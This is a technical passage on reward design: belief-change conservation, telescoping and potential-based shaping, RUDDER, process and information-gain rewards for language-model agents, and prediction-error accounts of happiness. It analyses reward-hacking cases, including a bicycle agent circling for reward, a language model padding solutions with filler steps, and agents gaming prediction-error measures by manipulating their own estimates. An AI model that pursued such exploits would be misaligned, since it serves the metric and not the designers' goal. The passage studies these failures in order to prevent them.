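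(p₁ − p₀)² − [p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)] = (1 − 2p₀) · (p₁ − p₀)

The right side averages to zero if the expected change is zero. It is positive when a belief moves towards one half and negative when it moves away. The test therefore shows too much movement when strong beliefs tend to weaken, and too little when they tend to strengthen. The distrustful driller who started at 0.9 would show too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin connect movement and uncertainty reduction with four common psychological biases in this way. Because the equation holds for each step, a researcher can test a record of forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

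The beliefs of Augenblick and Rabin's forecasters moved too much, so they must have tended to move back towards the middle. The forecasters may have overreacted to news, but careless reporting would look similar. If someone who believes 0.9 throughout reports 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.9 again, the record shows two moves. Valuations are harder to test than probabilities because an outsider also needs to know how uncertain the agent was about its utility, which a single figure doesn't reveal.

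A failed test does not prove that someone updates incoherently. The agent with the biased coin conditions perfectly, yet its valuation still drifts. Noor and Yang cite a 2025 result by Pooya Molavi that generalizes this. Whatever the average of someone's later beliefs, those beliefs are consistent with conditioning under some view of where the signals came from, as long as they give no weight to anything the person had ruled out at the start. The data can therefore show that a person's beliefs didn't fit the world, but we can't blame the updating unless we also know what the person thought about the source of the signals.

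Large samples can also mislead. If a thousand people forecast the same election, a single surprise may move all their forecasts in the same direction, so the thousand records may provide little more information than one. Reported valuations may also drift for reasons unrelated to evidence, as when a forecaster is deliberately pessimistic or an agent's utility function changes.

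## Rewarding an agent for increases in its valuation

Suppose a designer wants an agent to improve its prospects, and so rewards it by the amount its valuation rises and penalizes it by the amount its valuation falls. A coherent agent expects these rewards and penalties to average zero. Whether they still give it an incentive depends on when they stop and on whether the penalty for a fall is as large as the reward for an equal rise.

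### Payments that telescope

The driller under contract starts with a valuation of 20. A favourable report raises it to 68 and earns her 48. If she then strikes oil, it rises to 100 and she earns another 32, for a total of 80. If the well is dry, it falls to −60 and she pays 128, for a total of −80. The figure of 68 drops out of both totals, because the first payment adds it and the second subtracts it. The same happens to every valuation between the first and the last:

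(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the last valuation is the true utility of the outcome, the total is U − V₀.

As long as the agent can't choose its own baseline, subtracting V₀ lowers every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the policies' ranking doesn't change. Suppose the driller has the free survey and no contract, so her valuation starts at 34. Her expected total is 34 − 34 = 0 if she drills only after a favourable report, 20 − 34 = −14 if she drills regardless, and 0 − 34 = −34 if she never drills. The best policy still ranks first, although its expected total is only zero.

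The designer has to keep paying until the outcome is known. Take the driller under contract who fully accepts favourable reports but only half accepts unfavourable ones. A report raises her valuation by 12 on average, so if the payments stop once she has read it, she makes an average profit of 12 from a survey that is no use to her. If the payments continue until the well is drilled, they again total U − 20, and the later changes in her valuation cancel the 12 on average.

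If the payments go on for ever, there may be no final outcome to anchor them. Suppose the designer pays for changes in some score S, which always lies between fixed bounds, and the agent discounts later payments by a factor γ. To match the discounting, the payment for moving from state s to state s′ is γ · S(s′) − S(s). Discounted to the start, the first n payments add up to

γⁿ · S(sₙ) − S(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero, so the total approaches −S(s₀) whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a score between 0 and 100 that starts at 20, the total after fifty steps is within about 0.5 of −20. The rewards at each step therefore give the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another.

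This result holds only if the reward includes the factor γ, as in γS(s′) − S(s). Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer instead uses S(s′) − S(s) as the reward. If the agent can move the score from 0 to 100 and back, it gains 100 and then loses 100 one step later, when the loss is discounted to 90. Each round trip is therefore worth 10, and the agent can repeat it for ever. With the correct formula, the rewards are 90 and −100, and the second is discounted to −90, so the round trip is worth nothing.

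### Potential-based shaping

A designer can add extra rewards to a real reward without changing which policies are best, as long as the extra rewards have a fixed total. Designers do this to speed up learning, because a program rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it first gets there, and small rewards along the way can guide it. Researchers call this practice reward shaping.

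Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the method its standard form. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. It leaves the best policies the same whatever function of the state is used as the potential, even a bad guess about which states are promising.

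Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, goes through the proof. Write Q*(s, a) for an action's score in the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · V*(s′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γ · Φ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · (V*(s′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The terms r + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaped reward. The remaining term is the highest value of Q* − Φ in the next state, discounted by γ, because V*(s′) is the highest value of Q* there. So Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped problem and is the optimal score for it. Shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the score of every action in a state, so it doesn't change which action is best.

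Klassen adds that the value of every policy falls by Φ(s), so a policy that was within 1 of the best is still within 1 of it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the original paper, also proves a converse. Adding any other reward, except a rescaling of the original one, may make a worse policy optimal unless we know more about the environment.

When episodes end, the potential of every final state has to be zero. Suppose a climbing robot receives 10 for reaching a hut at height 3 and nothing for reaching a summit at height 20, and either arrival ends the episode. If its potential is its height and there is no discounting, a climb from height 0 to the hut earns 10 + 3 = 13 and a climb to the summit earns 20, so the robot heads for the summit instead of the hut. If the potential drops to zero on arrival, the last step subtracts all the reward the robot received for gaining height,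 and the totals are 10 and 0. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the corresponding theorem for language-model agents with a fixed number of steps. If the final potential is zero, the expected shaped total is the expected true total minus the average starting potential. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states both requirements, a matching discount and a final potential of zero.

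*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training. The terms still cancel as long as each shaping reward subtracts the same value that the previous one added. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a model to predict how much more text a language model will write. Its potential is an estimate that depends on the policy, however, and the paper states that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the designer updates the potential and the policy together.

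### Using the optimal value as the potential

The most informative potential is the optimal value itself. If Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for an action is

E[ r + γ · V*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This difference is called the action's advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for every other, and its size is the value lost by choosing that action instead of the best one. Because the advantage is never positive, the running total is a supermartingale. After an unfavourable report, the driller without a contract has an optimal value of 0, so walking away has an advantage of 0 and drilling has an advantage of −28. After a favourable report, drilling has an advantage of 0 and walking away has an advantage of −68.

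The optimal value of every state in the shaped problem is then zero. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the action with the highest average immediate reward is also the best in the long run. It still has to average rewards, because any single reward depends partly on chance.

A designer who knew V* would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is an estimate of V*. In an experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Each move earns −1, and the agent goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt to move towards the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average, so Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. A square ten steps away has a potential of −12.5. Away from the edges of the grid, when the change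 in potential is added to the reward, an attempt to move closer earns 0.8 · 1.25 − 1 = 0 on average and an attempt to move away earns −2. Even this rough estimate is enough to penalise only the wrong action.

Many programs learn by keeping an estimate of Q for every state and action and correcting it with experience. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that such a program makes the same updates with shaping as it would without shaping if its initial estimates already included the potential. Shaping of this kind can therefore give the learner a better first guess without changing its goal.

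### Moving a delayed reward forward

A designer can replace a delayed reward with payments for changes in its expected size, instead of adding payments to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) does this for tasks where the whole reward comes at the end. The paper uses the analogy of a watch repairer deciding whether a certain brand is worth repairing. Repairs cost money now and delivery does later. If he knows the average delivery cost, he can add it to the bill at the time of the repair, and then he only has to average the repair bills.

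In RUDDER, the expected payment after each action is the change in the expected final reward:

E[payment] = q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here q is the expected final reward given the latest state and action, under the agent's present policy. Suppose a task gives a reward of 100 for success. The agent's first action gives it a 50% chance of success, and its second raises this to 80%. The agent receives 50 and then 30 for these actions, followed by 20 if it succeeds or −80 if it fails, so its total is 100 or 0, as in the original task. After the second action is rewarded, the expected remaining reward is 0.8 · 20 − 0.2 · 80 = 0. This is an example of the conservation property, which says that once the agent has received the full expected value of its position, later rewards average zero.

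The agent can therefore learn how good an action is by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that when the reward is left at the end, the number of updates a standard value-learning method needs can grow exponentially with the delay. They also prove that redistributing the reward leaves each action's advantage unchanged.

To estimate q, RUDDER trains a neural network to predict the final reward from the sequence of states and actions, then rewards the agent with the differences between consecutive predictions. Poor predictions slow learning, but the best policies stay the same because each episode's total reward doesn't change. On artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER was exponentially faster than the reward-shaping methods it was tested against. According to the paper, reward-shaping methods use a fixed potential and leave the original reward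 where it was, so much of the delay can remain.

### Cancelling every change

A designer could also do the reverse and compensate an agent for bad news. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a correction term of this kind for the agent that preferred a coin flip for $0 or $100 to a sure $49. When an agent that knows e learns something new, f, from outside, its utility changes by

T(e, f) = E(U | e) − E(U | e, f)

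The correction is the old valuation minus the new one. If the coin gives the agent $0, its valuation drops from 50 to 0 and the correction adds 50. If the coin gives $100, the correction subtracts 50. The corrected utility of the bet is therefore 50 however the coin lands. The sure payment is still worth 49, so the agent still takes the bet.

To see why decisions never change, average the correction over everything the agent might learn:

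Σ P(f | e) · T(e, f) = E(U | e) − Σ P(f | e) · E(U | e, f) = 0

The last step uses the conservation property, so an agent that chooses by U + T gives each action the same expected score as one that chooses by U. The correction must cover only evidence from outside the agent. If it also covered what the agent learns from its own choices, taking the $49 would lower the valuation from 50 to 49 and add 1 in compensation, so the options would score the same.

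We can multiply the correction by any constant without changing the argument. Multiplying it by −1 turns it into a reward for good news on top of the agent's ordinary utility. The bet is then worth 150 or −50, which still averages 50. Symmetrical rewards and penalties for news can remove the rises and falls in the agent's total utility or double them without changing its choices.

### Paying only for rises

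All of these schemes treat rises and falls alike. Suppose instead that the designer rewards rises but doesn't penalize falls. An agent with a guaranteed utility of 50 can stake it on a fair coin flip for 0 or 100. The bet doesn't change its expected utility, but it has an even chance of producing a rise of 50, so the average reward is 25.

The agent will even accept bets that lower its expected utility. For example, it might have a choice between a certain 50 and a 30% chance of 100, which has an expected utility of only 30. If it takes the bet, its valuation falls from 50 to 30 without penalty. It then has a 30% chance of a rise of 70, so its expected reward for increases is 21. If this reward counts as much as utility, the bet scores 30 + 21 = 51, while the certain 50 scores 50.

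The conservation property also tells us what such an agent is being paid for. Under a fixed policy, expected rises and expected falls are equal, so each is half of the expected movement:

E[rise] = ½ · E[ |Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ| ]

The agent earns more when its valuation moves more. As its valuation goes from 50 to either 0 or 100, it can expect to earn far more than 25 if it splits the move into small fair bets. The initial variance is 50² = 2500, and the expected squared moves must add up to this amount. Each bet of size d contributes d², so the agent makes 2500/d² bets on average. It earns an average of d/2 from each, or 1250/d in total. With bets of 1 it expects 1,250, and with bets of 0.1 it expects 12,500, although its chance of ending at 100 is still one half. If the designer penalized falls at a higher rate than rises were rewarded, the agent would avoid news instead.

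*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known case of one-sided rewards. A program had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning a reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

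Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of positions that leads to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal to encourage progress. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the agent can repeat the pair until it has collected more reward than the goal gives. If the designer instead uses potentials that increase by 3 from each position to the next, the agent also loses 3 when it steps back. The pair then gives −2, as it would without shaping. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of this kind to added rewards that no potential could produce.

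*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the reward functions it studies, which a language model writes, lack the potential-based form and so are not guaranteed to leave the best course of action unchanged. A bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course is best even if the agent can collect it only once. Bonuses at every step are riskier, because the agent can earn more by taking longer to finish.

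### Rewarding progress in reasoning

Language models that work through a mathematics problem usually receive a reward only if the final answer is right. To give more guidance, researchers train a second model, a process reward model, to score each step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added such scores to the reward for a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The model learned to pad its solutions with needless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, steps consisting of "ready" or "nothing" scored about 0.1 each, and the total reached 146. The model was less accurate than one rewarded only for correct final answers.

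As with the circling bicycle, every step earns a positive reward and wasting one brings no penalty. One remedy that Gao and colleagues tested, called Delta, sets each reward to the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The rewards then telescope, so their total has a limit however many steps the model writes. Delta made training more stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

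Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the probability of reaching a correct answer. But whose probability? If the designer uses the model's own, the reward is the step's advantage under the model's present policy, and adding it achieves nothing. For any weight α,

Q + α · (Q − V) = (1 + α) · Q − α · V

and V is the same for every step the model might take next, so the steps keep their order.

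Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a different policy, called a prover, which takes over after each step and tries to finish the solution. If the prover is too strong, it succeeds from any step, so no step seems to matter. Models trained with very strong provers learned only to rephrase the question. A very weak prover is equally uninformative because it fails from every step.

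One way to make a prover is to let the model try K times and keep the best attempt. If the model's chance of success in one attempt is q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose a good step raises q from 0.1 to 0.3. With K = 1, the reward for the step is 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the reward is 0.42. With K = 32, the chance rises from 0.97 to almost 1, so the reward is only 0.03. In a search experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32.

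If the designer added up progress under a prover over a whole solution, the sum would also telescope to the outcome minus a fixed starting value, because a finished answer is right or wrong whichever policy wrote it. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step with its own progress but not that of later steps. Their reward therefore changes what the model learns, and it could encourage steps that help the prover but not the model. Their theorem on improvement accordingly requires the prover to distinguish between the model's steps without disagreeing too much with the model about which are good.

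Models trained with their method had test accuracy more than 7% higher than models trained with rewards for outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The tests used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the weaker 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both.

### Rewarding confidence in the right answer

*Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2026) applies the idea to agents that search for information, rewarding each turn by how much it raises the agent's own probability of producing the correct answer. The designer knows the answer during training and can read this probability from the model, so the method needs neither a separate reward model nor human labels. *A²TGPO* (2026) builds on this method, rewarding each turn before the last for this increase and the last turn for the final answer.

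The conservation property does not make these gains average zero, because the designer knows which answer is correct. The driller likewise expected the survey to raise her probability for the truth by 0.18. A coherent agent can therefore expect some reward for almost any relevant evidence, even evidence that won't change its answer.

The gains telescope, so an agent whose probability goes from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.6 receives 0.5 in total. But it keeps the 0.5 even if it then answers wrongly, which breaks the rule that the final potential must be zero. To follow the rule, the last turn's reward would have to be the outcome minus 0.6, making the total 0.9 after a right answer or −0.1 after a wrong one. A related method also rewards wrong answers. *CIGPO* (2026) reports an average cumulative gain of 4.06 for correct answers and 2.10 for wrong answers in a valid format, and acknowledges that easier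 questions may explain part of the difference.

*IG-Search* (2026) instead rewards each search with the log-probability of the right answer given the documents the agent found, minus the average log-probability given randomly chosen documents. Since each search has its own baseline, these rewards do not telescope. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards feedback for changing what the agent does next, whether or not the change is an improvement. The expected reward is a mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. It is never negative, so the method has to combine it with a reward for the outcome. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gains to decide which partly finished searches to continue during training.

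Wang et al. report that their method consistently beat strong alternatives, but an independent comparison found less consistent results. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with four methods on the same questions and tested them in five combinations of model and format. The simplest method, which rewards only the final answer, had the highest average accuracy in three of the five. Rewarding information gain was nearly as accurate with Qwen3-8B (49.1% against 49.5%) but much less accurate with Qwen2.5-7B-Base (29.7% against 45.5%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's probabilities were too noisy to be useful.

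With Qwen3-8B, the agent trained on information gain also searched more, averaging 2.99 turns against 1.72 for the agent trained on outcomes. In a separate test, 40% of the documents retrieved by the information-gain agent overlapped with earlier ones, compared with 4% for the outcome-trained agent. An untrained model that continued the same searches had an overlap of 36%, which suggests that most of the redundancy came from continuing to search when there was little left to find. Zhao and colleagues explain that when the final answer is wrong, the gains dominate the training signal and lead the agent to keep searching. They tested only questions that an agent can almost always resolve within eight searches, so the extra searching might be more useful on harder ones.

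Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, train agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database. They generate each task from a complete correct solution, so they can score the agent's work after every turn. The score Φ runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the agent destroys work it has already completed. The agent earns a quarter of each change in the score, and these payments telescope to a quarter of the final score:

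R = (1 if the agent passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 · Φ(final state)

The training method runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average totals. If an agent passes 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time, and they tie, leaving nothing to reinforce. Keeping the final potential breaks the tie by giving an attempt that nearly finished a higher total than one that achieved nothing. Resetting it to zero would preserve the best policies, but because every attempt starts from the same state, it would add the same amount to all eight totals and leave them tied.

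A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one earns at most 0.25, but the ranking of policies can still change. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that never passes but always reaches a score of 0.8 averages 0.2. Hu and colleagues acknowledge such reversals and derive a bound on when they can happen. Their 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of a set of computing and mathematics tasks within five attempts, 65% more than the model they started from. That comparison does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the 1,170 new training tasks.

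## Prediction error as a goal and as a measure of happiness

A designer who rewards an agent for rises in its valuation is using good news as a means to something else. Some researchers propose instead that happiness consists of better-than-expected news, or that an agent could pursue such news for its own sake. Both proposals rely on the prediction error. A coherent agent expects this error to average zero under its own plan, so it can't expect to be happy on average in this sense, however good its prospects are.

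### Happiness as prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for a measure of happiness that would apply to a program that learns from rewards. They set aside whether such a program feels anything, and define its happiness as its prediction error:

happiness = rₜ + γ · V̂(hₜ₊₁) − V̂(hₜ)

where V̂ is the agent's own estimate of its future reward, which may be wrong.

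They reject the simpler idea that happiness is reward. In a process that never ends, adding 10 to every reward leaves the agent's best policies unchanged, but would make it look much happier if happiness were reward. Under their definition, the extra 10 disappears once the agent's estimates have adjusted. With a discount factor of 0.9, every estimate rises by 100, so the change in happiness is 10 + 0.9 · 100 − 100 = 0. Tripling every reward triples the agent's happiness, so the sign is meaningful, but we can't compare the size between agents.

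Happiness in this sense has two parts:

happiness = [rₜ − E(rₜ)] + γ · [V̂(hₜ₊₁) − E(V̂(hₜ₊₁))]

Daswani and Leike call the first bracket the payout, which is how far the reward exceeds what the agent expected. They call the second the good news, which is how far the agent's view of its future has improved. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a flight just before the crew announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive but the news is terrible, so overall she is unhappy. If she had already been sure that the plane would crash, the announcement would hardly change her expectations, and she would be happy about the drink.

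An agent can therefore be unhappy while its rewards are rising. In another example, Alice is in a trial of a drug that gives intense pleasure but damages health in the long run. When an injection feels good, she learns that she isn't in the placebo group, and the bad news can outweigh the pleasure.

Happiness can come from luck or from pessimism. Suppose a fair die pays its face value, which averages 3.5, but an agent thinks the die is biased and expects only 2.5. If the agent rolls a six, its happiness is the payout minus what it expected, or 3.5, of which 2.5 is luck and 1 is pessimism. Luck averages zero over many rolls, but pessimism adds 1 to the agent's happiness on every roll until it learns that the die is fair.

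Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero under any policy, because it has no pessimism left. The proof applies the conservation property to the running total. Because the agent knows its world, zero is the correct expectation for an outside observer as well as for the agent.

The result changes if the agent judges itself by optimal values but doesn't act optimally. Its expected happiness is then zero or less, because each mistake lowers the running total by the value it loses. For example, if the better of two actions is worth 20 and the other is worth 12, an agent that picks the worse one 5% of the time because it sometimes tries things at random earns 19.6 on average. With Q-learning, a standard method that estimates optimal values, the agent would learn to expect 20, so its average happiness would be −0.4. With SARSA, a method that estimates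 the value of what the agent actually does, it would learn to expect 19.6, so its average happiness would be zero. The Q-learning agent would be less happy because its standard is higher, even if both agents behaved identically and earned the same rewards.

### Comparing the definition with human happiness

Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from 18,420 people in a smartphone experiment by Robb Rutledge and colleagues. Each person made 30 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a 50/50 gamble between two amounts, and rated their happiness every two or three choices. Daswani and Leike dropped 762 people whose ratings never varied. They assumed that people expect future choices to yield the average of what they have received so far, and fitted one number per person for how fast the effect of past events fades.

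The happiness predicted by Daswani and Leike's model had an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation rose to 0.60 when they also allowed for people's tendency to feel losses more than gains. Rutledge's model, a weighted sum of sure rewards, expected gamble values and prediction errors, also reached 0.60. A model in which happiness is the reward accumulated so far reached 0.59.

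They call the result inconclusive. The average choice was worth only 5.5 points, but a single choice could gain or lose up to 220. When the expected reward is that close to zero, the prediction error is almost the same as the reward, so the experiment could hardly distinguish the two theories. The comparison was also uneven, because Rutledge's model used three weights fitted to human data. The fitted fading rates clustered near the two extremes, perhaps because some people reported how they felt at that moment and others how the whole game had gone.

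*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) uses a task that separates surprise from the size of the reward. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two cars. They could see each car's prize, which varied at random, but had to work out from past races which car was more likely to win. In one version the better car always had an 80% chance of winning, and in the other the two cars swapped chances every 20 races.

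Suppose someone thinks her car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. Counting a win as 1, she underestimated the result by 0.2. This error about the probability is the same whether the prize is 10 points or 80, but her error about the reward is 2 points in the first case and 16 in the second. Reported happiness followed the error about the probability much more closely, even though people took the size of the prize into account when they chose a car.

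This fits poorly with Daswani and Leike's definition, under which a larger unexpected prize should bring more happiness. Blain and Rutledge suggest that mood tracks whatever people need to learn, and they would expect prize sizes to matter in a task where people had to learn those too. But a model that used only past wins and losses fitted about as well overall as one that included expectations. It did worse when the chances were stable and equally well when they changed. The data clearly show that prize size mattered little, but are weaker evidence that expectations mattered.

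Researchers have since applied similar models to conversation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) uses the emotional tone of what people write as a stand-in for reward, and measures how far the tone of each message differs from the expected tone. A model fitted to people who talked to a chatbot predicted the average happiness of people who wrote in a journal, with a correlation of 0.47. However, *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that people in perception experiments tend to feel good when their predictions succeed, so the link between error and mood may depend on whether a reward is at stake.

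### The return to baseline

Psychologists have followed lottery winners, accident victims and people going through marriage or divorce. Daswani and Leike note that in most of these studies happiness returned to its earlier level after a while. Their definition of happiness predicts this, because people learn to expect their new circumstances and the prediction errors stop.

Suppose a job gives someone a reward of 10 a day, and she discounts by 0.9 a day, so she values the future at 100. One day her reward rises to 15. If she realises at once that the rise is permanent, she now values the future at 150, and her happiness that day is

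15 + 0.9 · 150 − 100 = 50

The next day her happiness is 15 + 0.9 · 150 − 150 = 0, and it stays there. If she instead corrects her estimate by a tenth of each day's error, her happiness is 5 on the first day and falls by 1% a day, so it takes about 69 days to halve. People who adapt over months behave more like someone who learns at this slower rate.

The definition doesn't explain why some people are happier than others even when nothing surprising happens. Daswani and Leike suggest that biological differences might account for this. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* uses a form of Rutledge's equation with a separate constant for each person's baseline mood, which allows for the differences but doesn't explain them.

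### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes prediction error as a way for an agent to choose its own goals. An agent that chose goals by their value would keep picking the nearest one it could easily reach. Gershman wants an agent that loses interest in a goal once it has mastered it, and so suggests choosing goals by their expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors that the agent will meet on the way:

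U(s) = E[ δ₀ + γ · δ₁ + γ² · δ₂ + … ] = V(s) − V̂(s)

Here δₜ is the prediction error at step t, V is the true value of pursuing the goal under the agent's policy, and V̂ is the agent's estimate. The sum telescopes if the estimate is bounded and stays fixed while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose an agent can choose between four mazes, and a maze's value is the discounted chance of getting out:

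| Maze | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Easier than it looks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No way out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harder than it looks | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

An agent that maximised value would keep solving the mastered maze for ever, but Gershman's agent picks the maze that is easier than it expects. Within that maze it acts as a value-maximising agent would, because V̂ is a fixed number and the policy that maximises V − V̂ also maximises V. As the agent learns, its estimate rises to 0.6 and it no longer has a reason to prefer that maze.

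To stop the agent from becoming indifferent to everything it has mastered, Gershman also considers a mixture:

α · V + (1 − α) · (V − V̂) = V − (1 − α) · V̂

With α at 0.5, the new maze scores 0.5 and the mastered one 0.45. Once the agent has learned the new maze, that maze's score drops to 0.3 and the mastered one is again the best choice.

If the agent's estimate already reflected everything it knew, it could not expect a maze to be easier than it looks. Its best guess of the true value would be the estimate itself, so every goal would have an expected prediction error of zero. The proposal therefore needs an agent with two sets of expectations, a slow estimate that produces the errors and a better-informed forecast of those errors. Gershman acknowledges that the agent has to anticipate its errors and that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. The paper reports no experiments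 of its own.

It does use the idea to interpret earlier findings about people and animals. People who overestimate their prospects should avoid information, because on average it will disappoint them, and people at risk of Huntington's disease do tend to underestimate their risk and avoid being tested. Agents that underestimate their prospects should seek information. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons gave up a guaranteed reward for a 50% chance of one, but only if a coloured light told them early whether it was coming. Gershman's explanation assumes that the pigeons undervalued the delayed reward, but the experiment did not measure whether they did.

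Gershman also cites people's preference for rising pay, even when it brings in less overall. Prediction errors can explain this preference only if people's estimates lag behind the pay schedule, so that the rises repeatedly come as good surprises. If someone knows the schedule and estimates its value correctly, the estimate already includes every rise and the prediction errors are zero.

### Cheating by changing the estimate

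An agent that wants large prediction errors can try to earn more reward, but it might also try to change its estimates. Over n steps, with the estimates otherwise held fixed, its total is

(discounted rewards) + γⁿ · V̂(sₙ) − V̂(s₀)

It can raise this total by lowering the starting estimate or by inflating the final one.

The prospects of the driller under contract are really worth 20. If she persuades herself beforehand that the well is certain to be dry, she starts with an expectation of −60. Her expected total prediction error is then 20 + 60 = 80, and no outcome can disappoint her, but she has only lowered her expectations and her prospects are no better.

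She could instead start at 20, read the report and persuade herself that it proves there is oil, whatever its contents. Her estimate jumps to 100 and she gains 80. This works only if the counting stops before the well is drilled, since she loses 80 on average when she learns the truth. But if she can also reset her estimate to 20 without counting the fall, she can repeat this and gain 80 each time.

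Daswani and Leike consider an agent that makes itself permanently pessimistic. If rewards are never negative and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent could fix its estimate at −100 in every state and never correct it. Each step then brings a happiness of

r + 0.9 · (−100) + 100 = r + 10

which is always positive. They object that such an agent would not act sensibly, because every state looks equally bad to it.

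They also show that pessimism can backfire. In their example, an agent can stay where it is and receive 0 at each step, or lose 1 by moving to a place where it can receive 2 at every step. A pessimist never moves, and its happiness stays at zero. An optimist is unhappy for one step, then finds rewards it had not expected and is happy until its estimate rises to match them.

Gershman, by contrast, says one advantage of expected prediction error is that it is "hard to game by self-deception." One of his two reasons is that an agent that made everything rewarding would soon learn to expect the reward. If every state gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the true value of every state is 10, an accurate estimate is also 10, and the expected error is zero. This reason covers an agent that tampers with its rewards, but it does not cover Daswani and Leike's pessimist, which tampers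 with its estimate.

The other reason, that inflating the errors (for instance by learning more slowly) would reduce the value the agent achieves, does not always hold. In Daswani and Leike's example, the discount factor is 0.5, so the better place is worth 4. Suppose the agent has moved there with an estimate of 0 and corrects the estimate by a tenth of each error. Its errors are 2, 1.9, 1.805 and so on, which add up to 40 without discounting. If it corrects by only a hundredth, they add up to 400, yet the agent receives the same rewards. With discounting, slower learning raises the total only from 3.81 to 3.98, and the total can't pass 4.

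A pessimistic agent can also work out accurate estimates and subtract 100 from all of them, rather than give every state the same estimate. The states keep their order, so the agent chooses as well as it would with the accurate estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, the subtraction adds 100 − 0.9 · 100 = 10 to every prediction error, or 100 to the discounted total. The agent only has to prevent ordinary learning from undoing the subtraction.

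Mixing in true value doesn't remove the incentive to lower the estimate either. In Gershman's mixed formula, lowering the estimate by K adds (1 − α) · K to the score. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and α is 0.9. No policy is worth more than 10, but lowering the estimate by 200 adds 20, so the deception would raise the score even if it left the agent with no reward at all. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, and therefore in how easily they deceive themselves.

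Whether an agent can game the measure thus depends on whether it controls the estimate. Gershman's agent chooses goals and actions while its estimate stays frozen, and under that assumption it can't use either cheat. Daswani and Leike's pessimist chooses its own estimate, so it can make itself as happy as it likes. Daswani and Leike conclude that an agent that deliberately maximises its happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner, and that we should instead hold the learning method fixed and ask which environments would make the agent happy. A designer could prevent the agent from changing the estimator directly, but the agent would still influence it through the experiences it chose to have.

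### Signed and unsigned error

Two methods from 2025 use prediction errors only to decide what a learning program should try next. The program learns its estimates from real rewards in the usual way and cannot otherwise change them. The methods differ in whether an outcome worse than predicted counts for or against an action.

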